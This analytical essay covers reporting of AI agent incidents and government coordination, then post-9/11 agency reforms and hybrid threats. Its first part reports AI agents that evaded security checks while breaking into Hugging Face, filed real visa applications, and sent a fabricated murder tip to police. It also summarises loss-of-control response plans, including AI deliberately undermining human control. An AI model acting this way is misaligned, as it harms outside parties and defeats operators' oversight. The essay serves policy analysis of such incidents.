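Wanting more facts is a reasonable excuse for waiting a day or two. A first notice on August 12 needed only the name of the portal, the date and a telephone number that somebody would answer. OpenAI could have sent other details as it learned them.

The Australian Federal Police told the same inquiry that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Services Australia had received the facts, but as a vulnerability report, and apparently nobody had the job of deciding whether to pass them to the police.

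On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by several agencies. It plans a new AI regulator and is considering a criminal offense of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", though some headlines said Australia would require companies to report AI incidents. The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see how Services Australia, one of the agencies that carried out the review, judged its own handling of the email.

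### Visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in October that one of its models had submitted a real government form on a live website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy, but when that failed to load, it found the real form. The State Department said separately that it had received 20 incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's tests and had processed none of them. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025, but other reports support the later date.

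If the later date is right, Anthropic's agents filed most of the forms after the company had begun looking for such behavior. In July it started reviewing transcripts of hacking tests, in which agents were not supposed to have internet access. It reviewed tests that allowed access to real websites only later. Starting with the most dangerous tests was sensible, but the others continued in the meantime. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

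The State Department already had the 20 incomplete applications but probably had no reason to examine them closely. Only Anthropic could connect them to a test, and it told officials on October 8.

Another Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent it through a public website on July 18. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

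### What a deadline would change

A developer's delay is the time it takes to discover what its agents did plus the time it then takes to tell those affected.

| Case | Agent acted | Developer found out | Developer gave notice | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 18–19 | About July 20 | 7–8 | 1–2 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
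| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 | 9 |

The delay was shortest in the only case where the victim discovered the intrusion on its own. In the other two cases, finding the incident took longer than reporting it.

A law requiring developers to give notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident would have brought the Medicare notice forward by 26 days, to August 15, still 57 days after the breach. The Philadelphia police would have heard six days sooner. To shorten the time between breach and discovery, a law would also have to make developers check their agents' records within a set time. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such a search, which covered about 50 petabytes of data. It has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents.

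Even a quick notice may come too late to stop an attack. OpenAI's agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. Notices sent after an attack mainly help victims repair the damage and other companies look for similar activity. Only the developer's monitoring is likely to be fast enough to interrupt the agents.

Wider reporting could also overwhelm the agencies that receive the reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs. At a hypothetical rate of one reportable run in a million, a billion runs would generate 1,000 reports. Someone would have to sort these by severity before sending them, or the next email like the Medicare one could wait much longer than 36 hours.

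### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

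The group has 120 days to report to the president on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Counted from the group's creation, the 120 days end on February 1, 2027.

The visa applications were the Force's first test. On October 9, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, it announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But PJ Media noted that the announcement specified no penalty, and the Force is reportedly chartered to consider whether the law should require such reports. For now, compliance depends on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

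Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). That makes the developer responsible for repairs but leaves open which official the developer should call, and several now have a claim to that role.

Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Force put Michael in charge of designing the process for reporting incidents. The FBI and CISA still have their usual roles when an AI agent breaks into a computer. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will keep the department's investigations from interfering with each other and be its main contact with Clayton's group. The Commerce Department's small center for testing AI models has the most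 relevant expertise, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people told the AP that reporting to the White House could bring the center more money and attention, while others feared political pressure on its findings.

Sending reports to many agencies is less of a problem if each agency passes them on, as the 2016 cyber directive requires. A harder problem is that some of these agencies can also punish the company. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law and the Justice Department prosecutes, so a developer's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. Australia plans to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would change their incentives in the way Sales recommends.

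Democrats in Congress have criticized the Force as a substitute for law. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authorization, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. A law may now be more likely. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win enough votes from both parties to override a veto. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted for it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

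### Deciding what kind of incident it is

On October 16, NIST, the federal standards agency, joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their main new term, "control incident", as an event in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

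By these definitions, the agents' internet access in May was at least a near-miss, and OpenAI would have had a category for reporting it. The definitions are less useful to a victim. When Hugging Face found an autonomous agent in its systems, it could not tell whether a criminal was directing the agent or a developer had lost track of it. A victim should make the same first calls in either case and classify the incident later.

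Two attacks at the end of November raised the same difficulty. Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed on December 1 that intruders had compromised data on Canadian federal networks, possibly with AI tools, according to Western Standard's *Carney confirms federal data compromised in suspected AI-enabled cyberattack*. 24 Chasa's *С помощта AI извършили кибератаката срещу британското министерство на труда*, citing Reuters, reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed of an attack on the work and pensions ministry suggested AI tools, and that he ordered a rapid review of government systems. Neither government has named the attackers, and there is no public evidence that an AI agent acted on its own. But a government that assumed a human attacker might not think to ask AI developers to check their logs.

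NIST had already heard about some of these problems at a May 14 workshop with more than 400 participants, held a day after agents at OpenAI began building their message board. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the November report on the workshop, ordinary security monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorized actions. Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can use many connected services, so responders also need to cancel its passwords and permissions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, because an AI system can respond differently to similar conditions. Suppliers and cloud companies often hold the records, so participants wanted contracts to require these companies to give notice and preserve evidence.

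NIST plans to update its federal guidance on incident response. A Senate bill from September would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, a job nobody has had since the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board.

### A plan for losing control

The 2026 incidents ended once people noticed them. Several researchers have written plans for cases where noticing an incident is not enough to end it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. Where regaining control would be impossible, Gruetzemacher recommends only prevention, mainly by making infrastructure harder for an AI to take over.

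He separates accidental cases, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. Responding to an adversary that adapts requires measures that officials escalate deliberately.

| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
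|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing the national network, limits on computing | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, an international response |
| Class 2 | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

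In each case, responders contain the system, then remove the threat before lifting any restrictions. If they reconnect the networks too early, they have to contain the system again.

The Hugging Face case does not meet Gruetzemacher's definition, since OpenAI could easily regain control, but it is a useful test of his categories. The agents' coordination looks like his accidental type, while their attempts to avoid automated security checks look more adversarial. Officials might have to choose a category before they knew which one applied.

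Gruetzemacher largely leaves out detection and verification, although he argues that a response should work even when both are poor. His argument is plausible for cheap measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing a test costs $100,000 and would prevent $20 million in damage if the alarm is real. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 0.5 percent, so an automatic switch makes sense. If shutting down a national network costs $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion in damage, the chance must be above 5 percent, and someone has to judge whether it is. Gruetzemacher says such measures need an authorization process at the level of national security, whereas governments could introduce circuit breakers now with little political difficulty.

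### How ready governments are

Most governments have not built the simpler parts of such a system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment of 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led for the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses. Emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises were also among the clearest gaps.

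The assessment used public information up to August 31, 2026, so it would have missed secret plans and everything that Australia and the United States did that autumn. It also measured whether countries had arrangements, which is weak evidence of how well they would work at night or over a weekend. An inexpensive exercise could test that. A developer in California could send a mock warning to another government at 2:42 a.m. local time, and both could measure how long it took to reach someone with the authority to act.

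## Reorganizing agencies after a failure

After a failure, a government can merge its agencies, appoint a coordinator over them, put some of their staff in a joint center, or change what officials gain by cooperating. The United States tried all four after September 11. Each would affect the ferry case differently.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone | In the ferry case |
|---|---|---|---|
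| Merger | One head controls the budget, staff and orders | Old habits and computer systems, and the boundary with every agency left out | The police and the bureau share a boss, but the landlord's report can still sit in a file |
| Coordinator | Someone can set priorities and assign a neglected task | Each agency still commands its own people | The coordinator can make one agency responsible for watching ports |
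| Joint center | Analysts can read several agencies' files in one place | Who has the power to act | An analyst could put the three reports together, if watching the terminal is her job |
| Incentives | What officials gain or lose by sharing | Who holds which powers and files | A supervisor who wants the arrest now gets credit for passing on the lead |

Changing incentives can help when officials refuse to share information, but it does little when nobody is responsible for asking for it. A merger is the slowest remedy and the hardest to undo, so it makes most sense when two agencies do nearly the same work in the same place.

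### Merging 22 agencies

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 from all or part of 22 agencies, with about 180,000 employees. The agencies included the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the customs and immigration services and FEMA. The merger left out the CIA and FBI, so it did not change how information passed between them, which is where the warning about Khalid al-Mihdhar had stopped.

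The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security worked best at the border. Immigration inspectors had belonged to the Justice Department and customs inspectors to the Treasury, although they worked at the same airports. The new department put both in one agency, so a single officer could check a traveler's passport and luggage.

The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security hurt FEMA, which lost its independence two years before Hurricane Katrina. Congress also left its own committees unmerged when it combined the agencies. The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that the department's leaders had to appear before, each of which could ask for something different.

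The merger also created overlap. Frank Foley, who compared American and British counterterrorism, wrote for Good Authority that intelligence units from Homeland Security and the Pentagon had moved into the FBI's domestic terrorism work. An FBI officer complained to him that people were "spending time away from actually doing things" to coordinate with the new department. The officer worked for a rival agency and may have been biased, but coordination would have taken some of the FBI's time even if the new department was useful.

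### A director with more duties than powers

The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011) calls the 2004 law that created the director of national intelligence the most comprehensive reform of the intelligence agencies in over 50 years. The law gave the director broad duties but left most of the agencies inside departments with their own heads.

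| Duty | Power that helps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove waste and duplication | Approves transfers of national intelligence money | Has only a consulting role on military intelligence money |
| Combine the agencies' views | Oversees the National Intelligence Council | Depends on analysts from other agencies |
| Make agencies share | Has a right of access and can issue rules | Must respect the legal responsibilities of department heads |
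| Assess protection against spies and leaks | Can evaluate the agencies' programs | The agencies run those programs themselves |

Critics sometimes understate the director's budget powers. Under the U.S. Code, agencies need the director's approval, or must follow the director's procedures, to move money between national intelligence programs. The *2012 US Code* also requires the White House budget office to release money for these programs at the director's "exclusive direction". But the money still passes through the departments, and the Pentagon manages a separate military intelligence budget.

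The law also limits the director to taking less than $150 million a year, and less than 5 percent of national intelligence funds, from a department that objects. For a department with $10 billion of such funds, the dollar limit amounts to 1.5 percent. The director can therefore move money from an old project to a new one, but cannot rebuild an agency against a secretary's wishes.

Congress authorized 500 new positions for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and up to 150 staff on loan for its first two years, according to Chapter 44 of the U.S. Code. The director can move people between agencies, but needs the budget office's approval and must follow procedures agreed with the department heads. The director can also block a department's choice of who runs an agency such as the NSA, though the department's secretary can take the dispute to the president.

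These powers are more useful for blocking action than for starting it. Anyone designing a similar post should list the decisions the coordinator will have to make in the first year and check which ones an agency could refuse.

### Joint centers in Washington and the states

The National Counterterrorism Center, which opened in 2004, brings together analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies and lets them search many of one another's databases. It also keeps the government's central list of known and suspected international terrorists. The center can plan operations and assign roles to agencies, but the law bars its director from running the operations. Foley thought the center had introduced useful formal methods of sharing information but could not end turf wars.

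Joint centers can do better when the agencies also bring the means to act on shared information. The Heritage Foundation's *Herding Cats* praises the task forces that direct drug patrols in the Caribbean and off the west coast of North America, where military, police and foreign officers work together. A French warship, for example, might use a task force's information to stop smugglers bound for Europe. Information sharing had improved so much that, by the paper's estimate, even twice as many ships and planes could not intercept every suspicious shipment the task forces identified.

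States and some large cities run fusion centers, where police, other local agencies and federal staff combine reports about threats. Homeland Security gives them grants and access to federal intelligence. In the ferry case, a fusion center would have had a fair chance of connecting the stolen uniforms with the landlord's call. It probably would not have learned of the wire transfer unless the foreign intelligence service had already reported it to the bureau.

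In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a harsh study of these centers. It examined the reports that Homeland Security staff at the centers had drafted for federal agencies over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The department's own reviewers canceled 188 of them, many because they contained nothing useful or might have violated people's rights. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, 94, or about 24 percent, had some connection with terrorism. The subcommittee found none that had helped disrupt an active terrorist plot.

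Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* describes one report about a Muslim group's list of recommended books and gives the government's estimates of federal spending on the centers, which ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion. Unless DHS can narrow that range, it can't judge whether the centers are worth their cost.

Homeland Security replied that the study was outdated and had ignored the benefits to local governments. The second point is fair, since a center that tells a sheriff about a wanted man may be useful even if it never sends Washington a good report. Dansky (2012), writing for the ACLU, a civil liberties group, noted that the full Senate committee also denounced its own subcommittee's study and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

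The role of fusion centers in uncovering a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway was disputed. Homeland Security officials said the centers had helped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), but the investigation began with an intercepted e-mail to an al Qaeda contact in Pakistan. Testing the department's claim means asking what information investigators would have lacked without the centers, and when they would have learned it from someone else.

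### Christmas Day 2009

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives in his underwear. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers overpowered him. Five weeks earlier, his father had told American officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen.

Agencies shared the warning much faster than the one about Mihdhar. The embassy reported it to Washington within days, and the National Counterterrorism Center put Abdulmutallab in its database. The NSA also had intelligence that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. But nobody connected that intelligence to the warning or moved Abdulmutallab to the smaller list that airlines and border officers used. Because his name was misspelled, the State Department at first thought he had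 no American visa.

The Senate Intelligence Committee identified 14 points of failure. It concluded that the National Counterterrorism Center was not organized well enough to do its job, and that no agency considered itself responsible for following every terrorist threat. President Obama also said the government had the intelligence it needed but failed to put it together.

The reforms had therefore improved sharing but not settled who must act on the shared information. The center responded by creating a group of analysts to pursue small leads like the father's. This change was much smaller than a reorganization and addressed the fault more directly.

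### The Boston Marathon bombing

The brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people and injured more than 260 at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013. Russia had warned the FBI in March 2011 that Tamerlan had become a radical and planned to travel to Russia to join underground groups. An agent on Boston's Joint Terrorism Task Force interviewed him and closed the inquiry that June after finding no link to terrorism.

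In January 2012 Tamerlan flew to Russia, as predicted in the warning. A computer alerted a customs officer on the same task force, but investigators found no record that he had told the FBI agent. The inspectors general of four organizations reviewed the case together and concluded in 2014 that the agencies had generally shared information and followed their procedures, though they thought the FBI could have investigated more thoroughly in 2011.

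Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, told Congress that his department had not known about the inquiry, although some of its officers served on the task force. The FBI replied that those officers could have searched its database. Both statements can be true, because an agency may not know about information that its staff posted elsewhere can look up. The FBI's detailees, for example, could read the CIA's cables about Mihdhar. Davis also said he could not be sure that his officers would have reached a different conclusion.

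The Boston Marathon bombing is weaker evidence against the reforms than the Christmas Day bombing attempt, because a merged agency might also have interviewed the man and closed the inquiry. The lost travel alert is stronger evidence against them, because the two officers involved were already on the same joint team.

### January 6, 2021

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. They had posted on public websites about bringing weapons and entering the building, so the agencies could have learned of the danger without a secret source.

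Homeland Security's intelligence office had found specific threats but published no report about them until January 8, according to the department's inspector general. Some staff had become cautious after the office drew criticism for its work during protests in Portland, Oregon, the previous summer. This fits Sales's argument about blame, since the criticism was for reporting too much.

The FBI's office in Norfolk, Virginia, sent a warning on January 5 about online calls for "war" at the Capitol. It reached the Capitol Police's intelligence staff but not the chief. In 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked all its field offices beforehand what they knew, a step he called basic.

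The fusion centers created after the September 11 attacks did better in the days before January 6, 2021. Washington's center recognized the danger, and centers around the country discussed it on a call on January 4. But they had no authority over the defense of the Capitol, and nobody had named a lead agency for the day. Homeland Security had not designated the electoral vote count a National Special Security Event, which would have put the Secret Service in charge of planning security.

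### Foley's case against structural reform

In *Why inter-agency operations break down*, Foley doubts that moving offices around will change much in the United States. He argues that the agencies' informal routines tend to survive a reorganization because staff repeat them mostly without thinking. The congressional committees that keep missions overlapping also survive. A reform that leaves both in place will produce new offices with the same conflicts.

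The New York subway plot supports Foley's argument. While the FBI was watching Najibullah Zazi, the main suspect, New York police detectives asked an imam about him. The imam warned Zazi, and the FBI had to act earlier than it wanted. Two accomplices later went to prison as well, but Foley notes that several others may have disappeared.

Congress also continued to create overlapping responsibilities. A defense law enacted at the end of 2011 required military custody for some foreign al Qaeda suspects, even those the FBI arrested in the United States. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, warned that the rule could cause confusion over who should handle a new prisoner. Two months after the law was enacted, President Obama issued waivers that left most such cases with the FBI.

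People who credit the reforms reply that nothing on the scale of September 11 has happened in the United States since, although al Qaeda and the Islamic State kept trying. They also point to joint task forces overseas, in which soldiers and intelligence officers together tracked down many terrorist leaders. Foley accepts that American counterterrorism has improved in many respects, but objects that agencies still damage one another's operations.

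British experience also shows that good cooperation between agencies does not prevent failures inside one of them, even one with a clear mission. Suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in 2005, and another killed 22 in Manchester in 2017. The public inquiry into the Manchester attack found that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity, partly because one of its officers did not report a piece of intelligence promptly.

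Foley's comparison measures friction between agencies, which is only one cause of attacks. He may also be too pessimistic about routines. In 1992 the British government transferred the lead against Irish republican terrorism in Britain from the London police to MI5 without merging them, and the two later became close partners. An American president could try the same with Homeland Security's and the FBI's domestic intelligence work, but congressional committees might object.

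### How to measure a reorganization

Several years without a major attack are only weak evidence that a reform worked. Suppose, for illustration, that a country suffers an average of one major attack every ten years and that a successful reform would halve the rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 37 percent if the reform did nothing and 61 percent if it worked. Someone who initially gave the reform a 50 percent chance of working should be only about 62 percent confident after those ten years.

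The country would need about 60 quiet years before the odds favored the reorganization by 20 to 1. Even then, the quiet might have another cause, such as a war abroad or the decline of the terrorist group.

Studying only successful attacks leaves out the cases in which agencies shared information properly. Inquiries into the Boston Marathon bombing and the January 6 attack on the Capitol show where the system broke, but no one holds a similar inquiry when a report is forwarded on time. Counting foiled plots partly corrects for this. The political scientist Erik Dahl examined 176 failed plots against American targets and found that ordinary police work, informants and tips from the public had stopped most of them. This suggests that new headquarters in Washington contributed less than their supporters claim. The count is an imperfect measure, however, because agencies can raise it by running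 more undercover operations against people who might never have acted.

Better evidence comes from events that happen every week. An agency can measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act, and how often the recipient replies. It can also send harmless test warnings without telling staff which warnings are tests. If 60 of 100 test warnings sent before a reform reach the right person within a day, and 80 of 100 sent afterward do, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 500 tries.

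Because states opened fusion centers in different years, researchers could also check whether local reports led to more federal investigations soon after each opening, while states without a center saw no change. They should also ask recipients whether they used the reports, because a center judged by the number of reports it sends will send more. An agency has to start collecting these figures before it reorganizes, when its leaders are usually in a hurry.

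### The intelligence director's office since 2025

Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she would shrink her office by more than 40 percent by the end of September. ODNI (2025) put the savings at over $700 million a year. The plan folded the centers on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats into other parts of the office, mainly the National Intelligence Council. It also closed a group that studied long-term trends.

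President Trump ordered more cuts in June 2026, when he made Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, acting director for 40 days. Estimates of the size of the cuts vary by source.

| Source | Figure |
|---|---|
| Gabbard's announcement | A cut of over 40 percent |
| A fact sheet on the same plan | A cut of nearly 50 percent |
| News reports of the 2025 plan | From 2,000 employees to about 1,300, or 35 percent |
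| Pulte, July 2026 | About 30 percent dismissed |
| Congressional aides, July 2026 | Little more than half of 2,000 employees left |

The aides' figure is probably the most reliable. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* bases its account of the latest losses on data the administration gave Congress. Most of the 200 were detailees who went back to their own agencies. The government still pays them, so it saves less than it would by eliminating 200 jobs outright, and the office loses the people who knew those agencies best.

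There was a good case for a smaller ODNI. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said the office had "grown far beyond its original mandate", according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. Leading Democrats also accepted some reductions. But the cuts did not follow a clear plan. The National Counterterrorism Center lost few people. The National Intelligence Council, which was supposed to absorb work from the closed centers, lost about 20, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

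The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director in July by 51 votes to 47. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes how weak the post had become. Days before the vote, Pulte had argued with the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, over how much to black out in documents about the 2020 election. Pulte wanted to release more but gave way. The law puts the director above the head of the CIA, but Ratcliffe had more influence with the president.

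Clayton has since moved the office back toward coordination. He ended Gabbard's project to declassify old files, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, and resumed briefing Congress on election threats. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) quotes a November NBC News report that he was asking some former staff to return, mainly detailees from other agencies. They may hesitate. Officials told Lillis and colleagues that people had come to avoid postings at the office, which were once desirable. Clayton's other jobs, including chairing the White House's AI task force, give him more access to the president but less time for the office.

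The cuts are an unplanned test of what a coordinator contributes. Five current and former officials told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. An official in Clayton's office said the council's output was close to "historic trendlines". Counting the assessments by subject and month would check both claims. Because the CIA stopped co-writing assessments in 2025 and the council lost its senior officers for Russia, China and Europe in 2026, the count could also help separate the effects of the two changes.

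## How adversaries use the gaps between institutions

The September 11 hijackers benefited from the gap between the CIA and the FBI, but there is no sign that they knew about it. Officials often say that other adversaries look for such gaps and plan to exploit them. A defender can look for gaps an adversary might find by picking a hostile act and tracing how news of it would reach the authorities. If the act were burning down the ferry terminal in our harbor city, the defender would ask who would see the fire first, what they would call it, whom they would be allowed to tell, and whether that person would believe them. Each answer can reveal a different kind of gap.

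| Seam | What divides the defenders | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | One agency may look only abroad, another works at home | Foreign hackers who use servers inside the United States |
| Threshold | The act could be a crime or an attack by a state | Sabotage in Europe; Chinese pressure at sea |
| Secrecy | Those who know cannot tell those who could act | Wartime radio messages that Dutch officials in London could not read |
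| Trust | Each service doubts the other | Two rival British services in the same operation |

An adversary that deliberately exploits a gap between institutions will probably look for another when the defenders close it, whereas one that was lucky may not notice the change. The best evidence of intent is an order, a captured plan or a defector's account. Without these, a defender can ask whether the adversary had an ordinary reason to act as it did, whether it accepted extra disadvantages to stay within the gap, and whether it changed its methods when the rules changed.

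### Jurisdiction: servers inside the United States

In March 2021 General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, testified about the SolarWinds and Microsoft intrusions. He said the problem was that "we can't see all of the dots," rather than a failure to connect them (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command*, 2021).

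The NSA can monitor a hacker's traffic abroad. If the hacker rents a server from an American company and attacks from there, the NSA is not allowed to monitor the domestic part of the route. The FBI can investigate, but it first has to learn which server to look at. According to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*, Nakasone said intruders could start using an American internet provider, do their work and shut everything down quickly. The companies that hold the records also faced legal barriers to sharing them and had little to gain by doing so.

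Nakasone was sure that adversaries were deliberately using American servers to exploit limits in American law. He told the senators that adversaries "understand the laws and the policies that we have within our nation". But he offered no intercepted order in the open hearing, and hackers have ordinary reasons to use American servers, which are fast and easy to rent. Traffic from an American address also looks normal to an American victim.

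Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers who don't consider American law use American servers in 60 percent of their operations, and hackers who plan around it do so in 90 percent. Finding an American server multiplies the odds that the hackers planned around the law by 90/60 = 1.5, so a defender who started at even odds should be only 60 percent confident that they did. Abandoning each server just before investigators could get a court order would be much better evidence. If 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second do that, the odds rise another sixfold, to 9 to 1, or 90 percent, as long as the two habits are independent within each group.

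Nakasone's testimony is more believable because he was not using the blind spot to ask for more power. He said his agencies were rightly limited, and told later hearings that he was not seeking new legal authorities, according to SC Magazine. Nextgov's *Director Says NSA's Domestic Surveillance Authority 'Rightly' Limited* (2021) reports that he thought the government could see more through partnerships with companies. If he was right about the hackers, letting the NSA watch American networks might only push them to rent servers in an allied country, and Americans would have given up some privacy for a temporary gain.

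### Threshold: sabotage that looks like ordinary crime

After a warehouse fire in London, a trainee detective noticed that Ukrainians owned the business and that it stored communications devices used by the military. Without that observation, police might have treated the fire as simple arson. They later established that Russian intelligence had organized it, according to Associated Press' *Europeans accuse Russia of sabotage campaign to daze security* (2025).

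*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that how a government labels an act of sabotage determines which legal and financial tools it can use. Police can arrest a man for burning a warehouse, but a government must name the people who paid him before it can sanction them. RUSI found that NATO's eastern members blame Russia more quickly and openly than many western European states do.

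The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, has counted 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026. Of the 172 perpetrators it studied, about 95 percent had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all acted at least partly for money. In *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), ICCT found that about half had traveled to the country for the job and left straight afterward, though people often describe the perpetrators as hired locals.

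Attackers who travel between countries also exploit gaps between national jurisdictions. An Estonian prosecutor told the Associated Press that attackers there used to be locals whom the police mostly knew, but were now foreigners they didn't know. A Moldovan who set fire to a Ukrainian restaurant in Estonia in January 2025 had never been to the country before. He fled through three other countries before police caught him in Italy.

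In November 2025 explosives went off under a freight train in eastern Poland. Officials blamed Yevgeny Ivanov, whom a Ukrainian court had convicted in absentia of plotting arson with Russian military intelligence. Poland's interior minister said Ivanov was able to enter the country because Ukraine had not told Warsaw about the conviction. Ukraine's security service replied that it cooperates closely with its allies. A court conviction is much easier to share than a spy's report, so the cause looks more like the lack of a routine for passing on convictions than secrecy.

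Other cases could easily have passed for local hate crimes. In September 2025 Serbian police arrested 11 people linked to several provocations in France and Germany, including pig heads left outside mosques in and around Paris. French authorities attributed the group's actions to Russia. Moscow denies any connection with the wider sabotage campaign.

Russia may have started hiring amateurs because it had little choice. European governments expelled many of its intelligence officers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and criminals were cheap and available. The cases then went to ordinary police, which could have been a lucky side effect. But Russia has since built more complex cells inside organized crime and trained some agents on its own territory, according to Poland's domestic security agency, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Russia kept working through criminals even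 as it spent more on them, which suggests that it came to value looking like ordinary crime, though criminals also have useful skills.

### Threshold: fishing boats and coast guards

China presses its claims in the South China Sea with its navy, its coast guard and a maritime militia whose boats look like fishing vessels. Güzel and Sergeant argue in *Challenging China's maritime militia* (2026) that this civilian appearance makes it hard for other states to respond.

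A government that sends a warship against fishing boats can look like the aggressor, but it may lose the area if it sends nothing. The Philippines faced this problem at Scarborough Shoal in 2012, when it sent its largest naval ship to intercept Chinese fishers. The standoff lasted for weeks. When the Philippines withdrew the ship, China stayed and took control of the shoal, according to the Quincy Institute.

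A 1951 treaty requires the United States and the Philippines to respond to an armed attack on either of them in the Pacific. In October 2025, after an encounter damaged a Philippine fisheries ship with coast guard staff aboard, an American spokesman repeated that the treaty also covers public vessels and the coast guard (Daily Tribune, 2025). The statement clarifies which ships the treaty protects, but not how much violence counts as an armed attack. In July 2026, Chinese coast guard forces injured a Filipino sailor at Second Thomas Shoal, according to CSIS's *Proving Ground* (2026). ACLED's *As South China Sea confrontations ramp up* suggests that a lethal escalation could trigger the treaty.

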